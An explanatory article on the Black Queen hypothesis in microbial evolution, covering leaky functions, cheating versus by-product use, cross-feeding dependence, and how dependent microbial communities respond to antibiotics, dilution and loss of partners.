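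A beneficiary that crowds out its suppliers reduces its own supply, so it matters that the suppliers are not competitors. The bacteria that remove most of the peroxide around *Prochlorococcus* probably do not compete with it for carbon or energy, so its complete lack of *katG* fits the prediction. Its competitors also remove some peroxide, but Calfee and colleagues consider it impossible to determine whether those competitors contributed to the loss of the gene. If competitors had been the main suppliers, the spread of *Prochlorococcus* could have weakened its own protection.

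### Yeast that keep one percent

Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, studied a function whose benefit leaks away almost completely. Baker's yeast prefers glucose and fructose, but it can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two simple sugars near the cell wall. The cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest drifts away.

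*Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an experiment in which researchers made a strain that lacks invertase and grew it with producers. The two strains usually ended up coexisting, even though the non-producers shared the sugar and saved the resources that go into the enzyme, which might have let them take over.

The captured 1% explains much of this result. When producers are rare, the liquid contains hardly any glucose, so the 1% a producer keeps from its own output is much more than a non-producer can find. When producers are common, glucose is plentiful, so the 1% adds little and the burden of making invertase matters more. *Games microbes play*, a short account of the experiments, adds that a simple model explains the coexistence if the benefit of sugar is nonlinear, meaning that a little sugar helps a starving cell a great deal but a well-fed one hardly at all.

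Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. Yeast that produce invertase also make less of it when glucose is plentiful. This reduces their burden when they are surrounded by other producers, and so reduces the advantage of a strain that has lost the gene.

In yeast, adding glucose to the medium made producers rarer and eventually eliminated them, according to *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* (Zomorrodi and Segrè, 2017). The worked example predicts this result when enough of the product comes from elsewhere.

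Sanchez and Gore later tested how well stable yeast populations could withstand sudden hardship by diluting the cultures, which leaves fewer cells to release sugar into the same volume. Every producer-only population survived, but only one of six mixed populations adapted to a fast deterioration, according to Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*. Six populations is a small sample, but we would expect this result if the mixed cultures had no sugar to spare.

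It is less clear whether this happens outside the laboratory. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, wrote that wild yeast strains vary in their ability to make invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them made it. The only genetic variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which had extra copies of the gene and made more of the enzyme. Bozdag and Greig suggest that differences in invertase production may reflect how much sucrose is available locally. The laboratory experiments are good evidence that a small private benefit can preserve helpers, but they don't establish that wild yeast ever needed this protection.

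### Coexistence over 1,200 generations

Coexistence could still be temporary, because one type might acquire a mutation useful enough to displace the other despite the balance between them. Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014), in *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, examined this with bacteria competing for a single resource in the presence of hydrogen peroxide. Only some cells carried a plasmid (a small piece of DNA separate from the chromosome) that let them remove the peroxide.

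Both types were still present in three replicate populations after at least 1,200 generations, though their proportions fluctuated as beneficial mutations arose in one type or the other. The cells without the plasmid continued to depend on those that had it.

The helpers also evolved. They came to remove peroxide faster than their ancestor did, and the plasmid became less of a burden to them. By the formula above, better helpers can become less common. If each helper supplies twice as much, R doubles from 4 to 8 and the helpers' share at the balance falls from 22.5% to about 11%. Kallus, Miller and Libby found a similar effect in *Paradoxes in leaky microbial trade*, using a more elaborate model in which two cell types make two products and adjust how much they make of each. A type that becomes more efficient at making a product can end up as a smaller share of the population.

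### Which species becomes the helper

The balance determines how much of the function remains but not which species performs it. The 2012 paper suggested that helpers may have been the slowest to lose the function, which would make the role largely a matter of luck. An experiment with two bacterial strains suggests that which one becomes the helper can be quite predictable.

In *Market forces determine the distribution of a leaky function*, Adkins-Jablonsky, Clark and colleagues (2021) used two strains of *E. coli* that lived on different resources. The strains differed genetically only in the mutation that separated their diets, but the researchers treated them as two species because they occupied separate niches. The leaky function was antibiotic resistance. Resistant cells removed the antibiotic from their surroundings, which also protected sensitive cells.

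Sensitive cells of both species quickly invaded communities of resistant ones. Resistant and sensitive cells then coexisted for 500 generations, but in 15 of the 18 populations one species became entirely sensitive, and it was the same species each time. If the two species had been equally likely to become the beneficiary, the chance of all 15 populations agreeing would have been about 1 in 16,000.

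Without the antibiotic, the resistance gene slowed both species equally, so neither would have benefited more than the other from losing it. But the species that became the sole helper had less natural resistance to the antibiotic, so losing the gene would have harmed it more.

The formula from the 2012 paper shows why this difference decides the outcome. Suppose losing the gene speeds up growth by 10% in both species. Without any protection, the fragile species cannot grow at all, while the hardy one grows at half speed. The fragile species stops losing the gene when the supply of protection falls to 90% of what is needed. The shortage then slows the hardy species' sensitive cells by only 5%, so they still outgrow its resistant ones. As long as the fragile species can maintain the supply by itself, the hardy species loses the gene completely.

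Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues compare this with comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should specialise in what it gives up least to produce. A species that would grow badly without resistance gives up little by keeping the resistance gene, even if it is no better than its neighbour at removing the antibiotic. In their model, species end up dividing several leaky functions efficiently between them. This result favours the strong version of the hypothesis that Fullmer and colleagues describe over the idea that a few helpers keep every function.

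*Prochlorococcus* is extremely sensitive to peroxide and yet became the beneficiary, but it is not clearly a counterexample, because some of that sensitivity is probably a result of losing its defences. To find out, we would have to compare *Prochlorococcus* with its neighbours as they were before any of them lost their defences, which is no longer possible.

### What moves the balance

Unlike in the worked example, helpers do not always meet their own needs completely, and the leak can vary. Yeast producers get most of their sugar from the common pool, so how many of them remain depends heavily on how much they capture directly. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that producers spread through a microbial population when they could keep more of the resource for themselves.

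The leak can also evolve. Morris and colleagues note that some products leave or enter cells by active transport, which mutations can alter. A helper that released less would outcompete helpers that released more, unless releasing the product also benefited the helper. In the example, if R fell from 4 to 2, the helpers' share would double, and if it fell below 0.9, the beneficiaries would die out. Such a decline is unlikely with peroxide removal, where the leak is almost unavoidable.

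Spatial structure usually favours helpers because it keeps more of the product near the cell that made it, where that cell and its relatives can use it. *Games microbes play* reports that structure always helped the yeast producers, although an earlier theory had predicted otherwise. Structure also put auxotrophs at a disadvantage in the chambers Ramesh and colleagues used. Morris and colleagues accept that structure affects which lineages lose a function and how much of the product remains, but they do not think it prevents such losses in general.

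Uppal and Vural (2019), in *Evolution of specialized microbial cooperation in dynamic fluids*, simulated cells and their products drifting through a moving fluid. The cells could release two useful products, and each mutation switched the release of one product on or off. Every cell also released waste that slowed its neighbours' growth. The cells gathered into clumps that grew and split.

Within a clump, cells that released one product outgrew cells that released both, and cells that released neither grew fastest. But a clump taken over by non-producers no longer makes its own supply, while clumps of producers can keep growing and splitting. Cells that made both products therefore persisted under some conditions, even though mutants could outgrow them locally. Under other conditions, non-producers arose and destroyed every community. The outcome depended as much on diffusion, flow and how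 quickly the products decayed as on the resources a cell saved.

The helpers' share could also fall below the balance if the shortage came some time after the loss of helpers. Suppose the beneficiaries in the worked example have stored enough of the product to grow at full speed for ten helper generations after the helpers' share reaches 22.5%. The ratio of beneficiaries to helpers would keep rising by about 8% per generation. When the stores ran out, helpers would make up 12% of the population, the supply would be less than half of what beneficiaries needed, and beneficiaries would grow about half as fast as helpers.

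The helpers would then recover, so their numbers would probably swing repeatedly around the balance. This is inferred from the formula, not shown by experiment, though the mathematician Benjamin Allen, quoted by Technology Networks, describes the yeast experiments as leading to "cycles of cooperation and exploitation". The swings would be most dangerous in a small population, where the last few helpers could die by chance before their numbers could recover.

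### When the loss does not stop

The loss of a function stops spreading only if helpers do better than beneficiaries once helpers are rare. Zomorrodi and Segrè used reconstructions of whole metabolic networks to work out when this happens. For each pair of strains, they calculated how fast each strain could grow if it had to release a set amount of a product and could take up whatever the other released. They then looked for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither strain could grow faster by changing only its own strategy.

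They began with yeast and varied how much energy invertase required and how much of the sugar its producer captured. The model reproduced the three outcomes known from experiments:

| Type of game | When it occurs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually beneficial | Invertase takes little energy and the producer captures a lot of sugar | Producers take over |
| Snowdrift | Intermediate values | Both types coexist |
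| Prisoner's dilemma | Invertase takes a lot of energy or the producer captures little sugar | Non-producers take over and the population collapses |

Zomorrodi and Segrè then modelled *E. coli* that leaked one of the 20 amino acids. They found that, for each amino acid, non-producers took over and the community collapsed once leakiness passed a certain level. In the worked example, by contrast, a larger leak reduces the helpers' share but never eliminates them.

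The two calculations differ in how leaking affects the helper. In the worked example, leaking uses no additional resources, which is a reasonable assumption for peroxide removal. In the metabolic model, a cell has to make every molecule it releases, so a larger leak slows its growth. If the leak is large enough, the helper cannot sustain itself even when it is rare, and nothing stops the non-producers from taking over.

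Zomorrodi and Segrè infer that natural *E. coli* leak less than this threshold. Published measurements show that *E. coli* tend to leak less of the amino acids that take more resources to make, which is consistent with the inference but does not test the threshold directly. Ordinary *E. coli* may be far below the threshold, because the wild type leaked very little in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues.

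When two amino acids leak, strains can keep losing the ability to make them until no strain makes both, without causing a collapse. Zomorrodi and Segrè examined 189 pairs of amino acids. At leak levels that a full producer could sustain, 139 of the pairs had two possible equilibria. In one, a strain that made both amino acids supported a strain that made neither. In the other, two strains each made one and fed each other. At some higher leak levels, only the cross-feeding strains could survive.

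The equilibrium the simulated bacteria reached depended on the order in which the mutants appeared. The two cross-feeding strains died out if the strain that made neither amino acid was present from the start, but they could usually resist that strain if they had established themselves first. With only one amino acid, the starting proportions had not affected the equilibrium.

The simulations track only each strain's share of the population, and Zomorrodi and Segrè acknowledge that changes in the population's total size could alter the results. In yeast, a smaller population releases less sugar, which can make it shrink further. A mixture that is stable in a dense culture may therefore fail in a sparse one, even if the proportion of producers is the same.

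## Cheating, by-products and cooperation

Biologists often use the word "cheat" for a cell that lives on its neighbours' products. Whether the word fits depends largely on why the neighbours make the product. It fits the non-producers in Zomorrodi and Segrè's simulations, which could drive out the cells that fed them. It fits *Prochlorococcus* less well, because the bacteria that remove peroxide around it may lose nothing by doing so.

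### Why the supplier makes the product

One possible reason is that the product helps the supplier's relatives. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition for selection to favour this:

rB > C

C is the reproduction that the supplier gives up, and B is the reproduction that the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the supplier's gene. If making a product slows a cell's growth by 2% and speeds up a neighbour's by 5%, selection favours making it only when r is above 0.4. Cells don't have to recognise their relatives for this to work. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) explains that it is enough for offspring to stay close by, because neighbours then tend to be relatives.

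In Hamilton's rule, C is the supplier's loss and B is another organism's gain. In the Black Queen condition, B > C, both apply to the mutant, with B as its saving and C as its lost growth. Hamilton's rule explains why cells actively make a public good, while the Black Queen condition explains why a cell can stop making one, whether or not its neighbours are relatives.

In public-goods cheating, some cells use the product without helping to make it, and the producers suffer. Morris and colleagues give the example of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells gather into fruiting bodies. Most of the cells do not reproduce but form the stalk and outer layer, which let the others spread as spores. Mutants that rarely become stalk cells leave more than their share of spores. As these mutants multiply, the whole population may produce fewer spores.

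Making a public good can, however, benefit the producer. West and colleagues show this with an example of groups of two, in which a producer gives up 0.1 units of fitness to make a good worth 0.3 units, which the pair shares equally. If its partner makes nothing, the producer gains 0.05 units overall and the partner gains 0.15. The producer does worse than its partner but better than if it had made nothing, so selection can favour production even among unrelated individuals.

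In by-product mutualism, one organism uses what another discards. West and colleagues' example of a by-product is elephant dung, which feeds dung beetles. The elephant has to get rid of the dung anyway, so it gives up nothing for the beetles. The relationship is a mutualism if both sides benefit, as when two species of bacteria feed on each other's waste.

In Black Queen loss, the helper needs the function for itself, and some of the benefit leaks out to its neighbours. The beneficiary's ancestors also performed the function, which distinguishes this dependence from a dung beetle's use of other animals' waste.

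| | Public-goods cheating | By-product mutualism | Black Queen loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier gives up | Resources for a product that others share | Nothing extra | Resources for a function it needs anyway |
| Who suffers | Producers | Nobody | Helpers, if they and the beneficiaries compete for the same limiting resource |
| Whether relatedness matters | Yes, unless producers get enough of the benefit themselves | No | Not for the loss itself, though it can affect which lineage loses the function |
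| What happens if the user disappears | Producers do better | The supplier carries on, or does worse if it used the other's waste | The helper keeps the function; it grows better if the two competed and worse if the beneficiary fed it |

The effect on the supplier also depends on the product. A cell that takes up an amino acid leaves less for its neighbours, including the cell that leaked it. In Ramesh and colleagues' chambers, wild-type cells grew slightly more slowly when many auxotrophs were nearby. But *Prochlorococcus* uses up nothing by living in water that *Alteromonas* has made safer, so *Alteromonas* would be no better protected without it.

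### Whether beneficiaries are cheats

Morris and colleagues answer that beneficiaries harm helpers only if the same resource limits the growth of both. This can be true when a mutant first appears, because it competes with its ancestors, and Morris and colleagues accept that "cheater" might apply at that stage. If different resources limit the two, the beneficiary gains and the helper is unaffected.

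The helper may also benefit. Carbon from photosynthesis probably limits the ocean bacteria that feed on organic matter, and *Prochlorococcus* supplies much of it in many regions. If losing genes allowed *Prochlorococcus* to photosynthesise more, it may have supplied more carbon to the bacteria that protect it. But *Prochlorococcus* competes for nutrients with *Synechococcus*, which also removes peroxide, so the same loss could have harmed that helper.

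West and colleagues define cheats differently, as individuals that do not cooperate, or do less than their share, but can benefit from the cooperation of others. By this definition, cheats cannot exist without cooperation. West and colleagues count a trait as cooperative only if selection favours it at least partly because of its effect on the recipient. Elephant dung does not meet this condition. Catalase in *Alteromonas* appears not to meet it either, because the enzyme protects the cell that makes it whether or not *Prochlorococcus* is nearby.

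*Prochlorococcus* would therefore be a competitor that needs fewer resources, and not a cheat even towards *Synechococcus*. This seems the better use of the word "cheat", because competitors often harm each other without cheating.

A product can be cooperative within a species but only a by-product for other species. Hesse and O'Brien give the example of siderophores, molecules that keep iron dissolved. Selection probably favours making them partly because they help the producer's close relatives, so a mutant of the same species that stopped making them would be a cheat, whereas another species that uses them benefits only incidentally. In metal-polluted compost, siderophores and other detoxifying compounds from one species helped copper-sensitive species to grow, but not enough for them to exploit the producer.

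### From mutual losses to cooperation

Black Queen losses can lead to cooperation even though they do not start with it. Hesse and O'Brien describe how this could happen in four steps:

1. Two strains each perform two leaky functions.
2. One strain loses the first function and relies on the other strain for it.
3. The other strain loses the second function, so each now depends on the other.
4. Selection favours a higher output in each strain because a better-supplied partner provides more in return.

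Only the fourth step meets West and colleagues' test for cooperation. In the first three steps, each strain makes what it needs for its own use, and the excess leaks out. The test depends on what maintains a trait now, not on how it began, so an accidental leak can later become cooperation.

In Fullmer and colleagues' strong version of the hypothesis, "mutual cheating leads to mutual dependencies and therefore cooperation". But mutual dependence could last indefinitely without leading to cooperation, because a strain that raises its output also helps its own competitors.

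Suppose that raising its output slows a cell's growth by 1%, and that the partner's response speeds up the growth of every cell nearby by 5%. The cell that raised its output gains 4% overall, while cells that kept theirs the same gain the full 5%. All of them grow faster, but the type that raised its output becomes a smaller share of the population. If that cell were closer to the partner, so that the response sped up its growth by 5% and the other cells' by only 2%, it would still gain 4% overall and its type would become more common.

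This may partly explain why, in Bunbury and colleagues' experiment, the *E. coli* strain that released more vitamin B12 lost ground even when algae were present. Cooperation should arise more easily in biofilms, where cells tend to live beside close relatives. Fullmer and colleagues cite work on the cholera bacterium, which can form a thick biofilm where more of a public good goes to the cells that make it.

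It is hard to tell whether two wild species have reached the fourth step. Hesse and O'Brien point out that researchers would need to compare the cooperating strains with similar strains that do not take part in the exchange, to show that the cooperating strains make more than they would for themselves.

### Rival explanations

The hypothesis treats leaks as unavoidable, but leaking might also help the leaker. *The advantage of leakage of essential metabolites* (Yamagishi, Saito and Kaneko, 2019) models a cell that uses an enzyme to build itself from a precursor. The cell's growth rate is proportional to the concentration of each, and growth dilutes everything inside the cell.

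If some of the precursor leaks out, growth slows at first, so the enzyme becomes less dilute. The enzyme also helps to produce more of itself, and its increase can outweigh the loss of precursor. When the concentrations settle, the growth rate is:

μ = aS / (bM + c)

Here S is the concentration of raw material in the cell, M is the concentration of the precursor, and a, b and c are constants. If b and c are both 1, a leak that lowers M from 1 to 0.8 raises growth by about 11%, as long as S stays the same.

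A leak can also help a cell that turns too much of its raw material into one product. Losing some of that product can reduce the amount of the enzyme that makes it, leaving more raw material for the rest of the cell. Both effects require reactions that involve at least two molecules. Yamagishi and colleagues found that such advantages were common even in randomly generated reaction networks.

In one model, leaking a chemical corrects an imbalance inside the cell, but the chemical builds up outside and slows further leakage. A neighbour that consumes it therefore helps the leaker grow. Real cells could presumably correct the imbalance by making less of the chemical, so it is unclear how often leaking is the best solution. Even if it often is, a neighbour could still benefit from losing its own pathway for making the chemical. The model mainly challenges the idea that helpers are just unlucky,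 and it could explain why some avoidable leaks persist.

Dependence can also begin when an organism gains a gene, such as one for feeding on a neighbour's waste. Hesse and O'Brien expect such a gain to cause less competition between neighbours than a loss does, because the cell has a new food. A cell that stops making an amino acid still needs the same sugar as its neighbours, and the resources it saves might help it displace the cells that supply the amino acid.

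Broken genes, such as the remains of METE in *Volvox*, sometimes show that a gene was lost. When no trace of a gene remains, loss must be inferred by comparing related species. Gaining one function may also make it easier to lose another, since a cell that acquires a better way to import a compound has less need to make it.

Alternatively, dependence may bring no advantage. According to the theory of constructive neutral evolution, complexity can build up by chance. Once neighbours supply a compound, mutations that break a cell's own pathway do no harm, so they can spread by genetic drift. Far more mutations can break a pathway than can repair it, so the dependence tends to deepen. The Gray Queen hypothesis applies this theory to microbial communities. Many biologists think neutral change should be the default explanation until there is evidence of an advantage.

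*Metabolic Complementation in Bacterial Communities* describes how both chance and selection could explain complementary losses in bacteria that live inside a host's cells. Their small populations lose genes irreversibly by chance, and the remaining bacteria may then complement one another without being fitter as a result. Selection could also favour these losses, because a host has to feed its bacteria and may do better if they meet its needs with less protein.

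Under the N × s rule, neutral decay is a sensible default explanation for small populations, such as bacteria inside insects, but a weaker one for the most abundant ocean bacteria, provided that the estimated savings are roughly right. With the effective population size that Caceres and colleagues give for phytoplankton, a saving of 0.2% makes N × s about 20,000, far too large for chance to decide the outcome.

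The evidence from nature remains mostly indirect. Researchers have been unable to grow the vast majority of bacterial species in the laboratory, perhaps as many as 99.9%, and some take this as a sign that most bacteria depend on others. Hesse and O'Brien note that laboratory conditions may instead be too unlike natural ones. Tests of natural communities usually find few helpful interactions, but they are biased against finding them because they use species that can grow alone, often in rich media where competition is more likely.

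Experiments provide better evidence, but few exist, and most use closely related strains. They show that the process can happen, but not how much of the dependence in nature it explains.

### Whether the hypothesis is new

Biologists knew about public goods and cheats before the Black Queen hypothesis was named. Morris and colleagues present the hypothesis partly as a common framework for cases that had been studied separately. They cite a 1986 model by Lenski and Hattingh in which two competitors coexist on one resource in the presence of an antibiotic.

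The hypothesis's more original claim is that selection will remove an essential function from any species whose neighbours leak enough of the product, even if those neighbours are unrelated and gain nothing from helping. Hamilton's rule does not explain why *Prochlorococcus* would lose catalase among distantly related bacteria. By-product mutualism explains why the benefit is available, but not why a species that uses it would lose the function itself.

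Using B > C to explain results after the fact can be circular, because the condition can seem to fit any outcome. One could infer that the leak was large enough whenever a species has lost a function, and too small whenever it has kept it. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the leak from measurements. They found that it was far too small, which shows that the condition can rule out a loss as well as explain one.

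Comparing losses across many functions could distinguish the Black Queen hypothesis from its rivals. If streamlining alone explained the losses, species would mainly lose functions that use a lot of resources. If neutral decay alone explained them, species would mainly lose functions that their neighbours supply, however few resources those functions use. The Black Queen hypothesis predicts the most losses among functions that both use a lot of resources and leak benefits to neighbours. Researchers could test this by surveying genomes if they first measured how much each function leaks and how many resources it uses.

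## When a partner disappears

An organism that has lost a function benefits from the loss only as long as its neighbours supply that function. If it cannot grow without compounds that they release, biologists call the exchange obligate cross-feeding. A drug or drought that harms only the neighbours can then cause the recipient to die out.

A dependent organism can lose its supply if its partner dies or if dilution leaves too few cells for the exchange to work. The partner may also be replaced by a competitor or by a mutant that no longer releases the product.

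Most of the experiments use small sets of strains that all depend on one another. In most Black Queen losses, however, the helper can survive without the beneficiary. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often losing one species would cause the others to collapse.

### Why one shortage limits both partners

Suppose strain A needs lysine from strain B, and B needs adenine from A. Each hour, a B cell releases enough lysine for 0.4 new A cells, and an A cell releases enough adenine for 0.1 new B cells. If the culture starts with 1,000 of each, A gains 400 cells in the first hour and B gains 100. As A becomes more common, there is more adenine for each B cell and less lysine for each A cell. The ratio settles at two A cells for every B cell, and both strains then grow by 20% an hour.

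Now suppose an antibiotic stops B from dividing but not from releasing lysine, and A is fully resistant. With 1,000 B cells, there is still enough lysine for 400 new A cells an hour, so a population of 2,000 A cells grows by 20% an hour. Once there are 20,000 A cells, the same amount of lysine supports only 2% growth. If a current or a researcher's daily dilution also removes cells, the number of B cells falls, and so does the lysine supply. A's growth slows despite its resistance, because lysine now limits it.

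*A new flavor of synthetic yeast communities sees the light* describes an early experiment with this exchange in yeast. One strain could not make adenine, and the other could not make lysine. The researchers also modified each strain to overproduce what the other needed. According to *Synthetic Biology Tools to Engineer Microbial Communities for Biotechnology*, the pair could not grow together without this overproduction.

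### The most sensitive partner

Adamowicz, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-feeding modulates antibiotic tolerance in bacterial communities*, tested whether a community tolerates only as much antibiotic as its most sensitive member. Their test community had three species. *E. coli* consumed lactose and released acetate, which fed the other two. *E. coli* could not make methionine and got it from a strain of *Salmonella enterica*. *Methylobacterium extorquens* supplied all three with nitrogen.

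The researchers also grew each species alone, in medium that contained everything it needed. They then looked for the lowest concentration of each antibiotic that prevented growth. The median results, in micrograms per millilitre, were:

| | Ampicillin | Tetracycline |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* alone | 2 | 2 |
| *S. enterica* alone | 1 | 50 |
| *M. extorquens* alone | 100 | 5 |
| All three, feeding one another | 1 | 4 |

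*M. extorquens* could withstand high concentrations of ampicillin, but in the community it stopped growing when its partners did because it depended on them. When the medium supplied everything the three species needed and they only competed, the most resistant species tolerated about as much antibiotic as it did alone.

The community tolerated twice as much tetracycline as *E. coli* did alone, probably because tetracycline breaks down quickly in light and some of it was gone before the partners had released the nutrients *E. coli* needed to grow. Leaving the medium to stand for 20 hours before adding *E. coli* also raised the concentration the bacterium could tolerate. On agar, *M. extorquens* partly protected its partners from ampicillin by making an enzyme that destroys the drug, although it still tolerated less ampicillin with them than alone.

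The effect was much smaller in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, because it can grow a little on mucus without its partners. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, it can feed on what other bacteria release as they break down mucus. Alone, it grew equally well at every ampicillin concentration up to 25 micrograms per millilitre. When it fed on the other bacteria's products, 5 micrograms per millilitre reduced its numbers by only about half.

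Other experiments suggest that a mutually dependent pair can be more vulnerable to antibiotics than even its more sensitive partner is alone. In *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability*, Pauli, Oña and colleagues (2022) grew pairs of *E. coli* strains in which one needed tryptophan and the other tyrosine. They exposed 80 cultures of the pair to each of four antibiotics and raised the concentration over 15 transfers. With every antibiotic, the pairs died out more often than either strain grown alone with amino acids supplied. Ampicillin and kanamycin, which kill bacteria, eliminated every pair. Some pairs survived chloramphenicol and tetracycline, which mainly stop bacteria from growing.

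Even before this experiment began, the pair tolerated less ampicillin and kanamycin than either strain did alone. Adamowicz and colleagues had suggested that this might happen because a dose too low to stop either strain can still disrupt the exchange between them.

### Too few cells to feed each other

*Synthetic Ecosystems* gives a simple model of two strains that cannot grow without each other. When both are rare enough for crowding not to matter, and both have the same rates, the first strain changes as follows:

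dc₁/dt = αc₁c₂ − δc₁

Here c₁ and c₂ are the concentrations of the two strains, α measures how much each partner cell adds to growth, and δ is the death rate. Each strain grows only if its partner's concentration is above δ/α.

Suppose that δ is 0.1 per hour and α is one millionth per hour for each partner cell per millilitre. The threshold is then 100,000 cells per millilitre. At 200,000 cells of each strain per millilitre, both strains grow by about 10% an hour. If the culture is diluted tenfold, to 20,000 of each, both shrink by about 8% an hour, and each strain's decline speeds up the other's.

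Strains A and B had no such threshold because every molecule they released reached a partner. Dilution is dangerous when molecules drift away, break down or become too sparse for cells to collect. For example, *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations* reports that populations of the yeast that share sugar from sucrose need a minimum starting size to survive repeated dilution.

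### Losing a partner to competition

Partners that feed each other usually still compete for the same sugar. Mee and colleagues (2014) made 14 strains of *E. coli*, each unable to make a different amino acid. *High synthetic cost-amino acids reduce member interactions of acetate-degrading methanogenic microbial community* reports that they grew the strains in pairs, in threes and all together, and compared the communities after 400 generations. Strains cooperated more strongly when the amino acids they exchanged took more resources to make.

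When all 14 strains grew together, four dominated within a few days, as *Synthetic Biology Tools to Engineer Microbial Communities for Biotechnology* describes. Each of the four needed a different amino acid (arginine, lysine, methionine or threonine) and made the three the others lacked, so they could sustain one another and had little need of the other ten strains.

A partner can also evolve to supply less. Ye, Yang and Bai (2025), in *Asymmetric metabolic adaptations undermine stability in microbial syntrophy*, paired an *E. coli* strain that needed lysine with one that needed arginine. The pair seemed stable at first. Even if one strain started out 100 times rarer than the other, negative frequency dependence moved the mixture towards two lysine-dependent cells for every arginine-dependent one. But this feedback could not correct a change in how much each cell supplied. Some lysine-dependent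 cells evolved to make less arginine while still using their partner's lysine, and within 25 days, or about 35 generations, the partnership collapsed and the lysine-dependent strain took over.

Mutants that stop supplying a product are more dangerous if they can grow a little by themselves. In an experiment described in *Strengthen or Weaken* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), non-producers lost to producers when they depended on the producers completely, but won when they could reach just 10% of the community's maximum density on their own.

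### Why some communities withstand a loss

Some evidence suggests that dependence may be less precarious than it looks in these experiments. In *Cooperation increases robustness to ecological disturbance in microbial cross-feeding networks*, Oña and Kost (2020) used a model of population dynamics and concluded that cooperation can help cross-feeding communities survive disturbance. Earlier work had suggested that obligate networks had little potential to evolve. Hesse and O’Brien add that stress can make cell membranes leakier, so cells release more of the compounds their neighbours need. They cite evidence that helpful interactions become more common in natural communities under stress.

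Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the number of suppliers. Each strain in the laboratory pairs has only one supplier. In the human gut, 40% to 65% of species make B vitamins, according to Hesse and O'Brien, so a species that needs a B vitamin has many possible suppliers. Johnson and colleagues expect that losing the only producer of a compound would change a community drastically or even make it crash, but they note that several microbes can often make the same compound.

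Suppose a shock has a 10% chance of eliminating each species, independently of the others, and a beneficiary needs three compounds. If each compound has a single supplier, the beneficiary has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of keeping all three. If three species supply each compound, the chance rises to 99.7%.

Having several suppliers protects a dependent organism less when they share a vulnerability, such as sensitivity to the same antibiotic. The surviving suppliers may also have no surplus, because selection tends to remove it, so there can be a shortage until they multiply. *Colonization resistance in the intensive care unit* describes how, in patients, several gut species that do the same job may add stability, but losing a key species can disrupt cross-feeding and help pathogens colonize the gut.

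Redundancy may also run out suddenly. Thomas Clegg and Thilo Gross modelled communities as cross-feeding networks and found tipping points at which the network collapses and diversity falls abruptly. AZoLifeSciences' *Lab Perturbations Disrupt Cross-Feeding, Leading to Microbial Extinction* (2025) reports that even minor changes in structure can disrupt these networks, which may help explain why so many microbes die when researchers try to grow them.

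The pattern of exchange that best preserves coexistence also depends on the type of stress. *The network structure of cross-feeding impacts microbial community diversity under growth-inhibiting stresses* compared patterns among three species. When a stress slowed the growth of only some species, coexistence was greatest if the three fed one another in a ring. When it slowed a broad range of them, coexistence was greatest if every species fed every other. In communities of more than six species, a ring could make coexistence less likely.

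A community can change a great deal after a shock and still recover later. Johnson and colleagues cite a review of 247 studies in which 82% of microbial communities changed after a disturbance. Relatively few of those studies followed the communities long enough to see whether they recovered, so the 82% is weak evidence of how many never did.

Mathematical studies of stability often test only whether a community returns to its previous state after a small disturbance. Butler and O'Dwyer (2018), in *Stability criteria for complex microbial communities*, showed that communities in their model always do if the microbes only consume resources, but may not if they also cross-feed. A community that recovers from small disturbances could still collapse if it lost a species entirely.

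The experiments are convincing for communities in which each member has one supplier and no time to find another. They are a poor guide to a gut or an ocean with many suppliers, unless a disturbance harms most of those suppliers at once.

### Surviving without the partner

If the supplier doesn't return, a beneficiary may still survive by regaining the function. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, found that this happened surprisingly often. They paired an *E. coli* strain that needed isoleucine with one that needed methionine, then exposed 48 cultures of the pair to salt and another 48 to the toxic compound p-nitrophenol. They diluted the cultures 20-fold every two days, so any culture that grew less than 20-fold between dilutions shrank.

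The independent strain from which the pair was made coped with both salt and p-nitrophenol, but the pairs declined towards extinction. Then 37 of the 48 cultures with salt and 41 of the 48 with p-nitrophenol recovered. In all 78, only the strain that had depended on outside isoleucine survived, and it no longer needed it.

A model in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* had suggested that such rescues would be rare. In the model, each species grows more slowly when its partner falls below a critical number, which greatly reduces the chance that the two adapt in time. The *E. coli* did better because one strain could survive by becoming independent of its partner, which also made it tolerate the stress. If the stress had also been lethal to independent cells, they would have needed a second adaptation to survive.

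The isoleucine-dependent strain may have been the one to escape because it outnumbered its partner by 2.5 to 1, which gave it more chances to mutate. It may also have had more ways to replace the missing step.

### Which routes back remain open

The researchers had deleted the whole gene for one step in making isoleucine, so no mutation could repair it. Most of the recovered cultures they sequenced had mutations in other genes for making amino acids. In the cultures with salt, the mutations most often affected an enzyme that normally helps make methionine. This enzyme can also produce the compound that the missing enzyme made, and the mutations probably increased that side reaction. One of these mutations restored growth almost completely, while another restored it only weakly.

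How much of a pathway a cell has lost therefore affects which routes back remain:

| Route | Damaged gene | Deleted gene | Deleted pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the mutation | Often possible | Closed | Closed |
| Using another enzyme for the missing step | Possible for some genes | Possible for some genes | Very unlikely |
| Acquiring genes from another cell | Possible | Possible | Harder, because the cell needs several genes |

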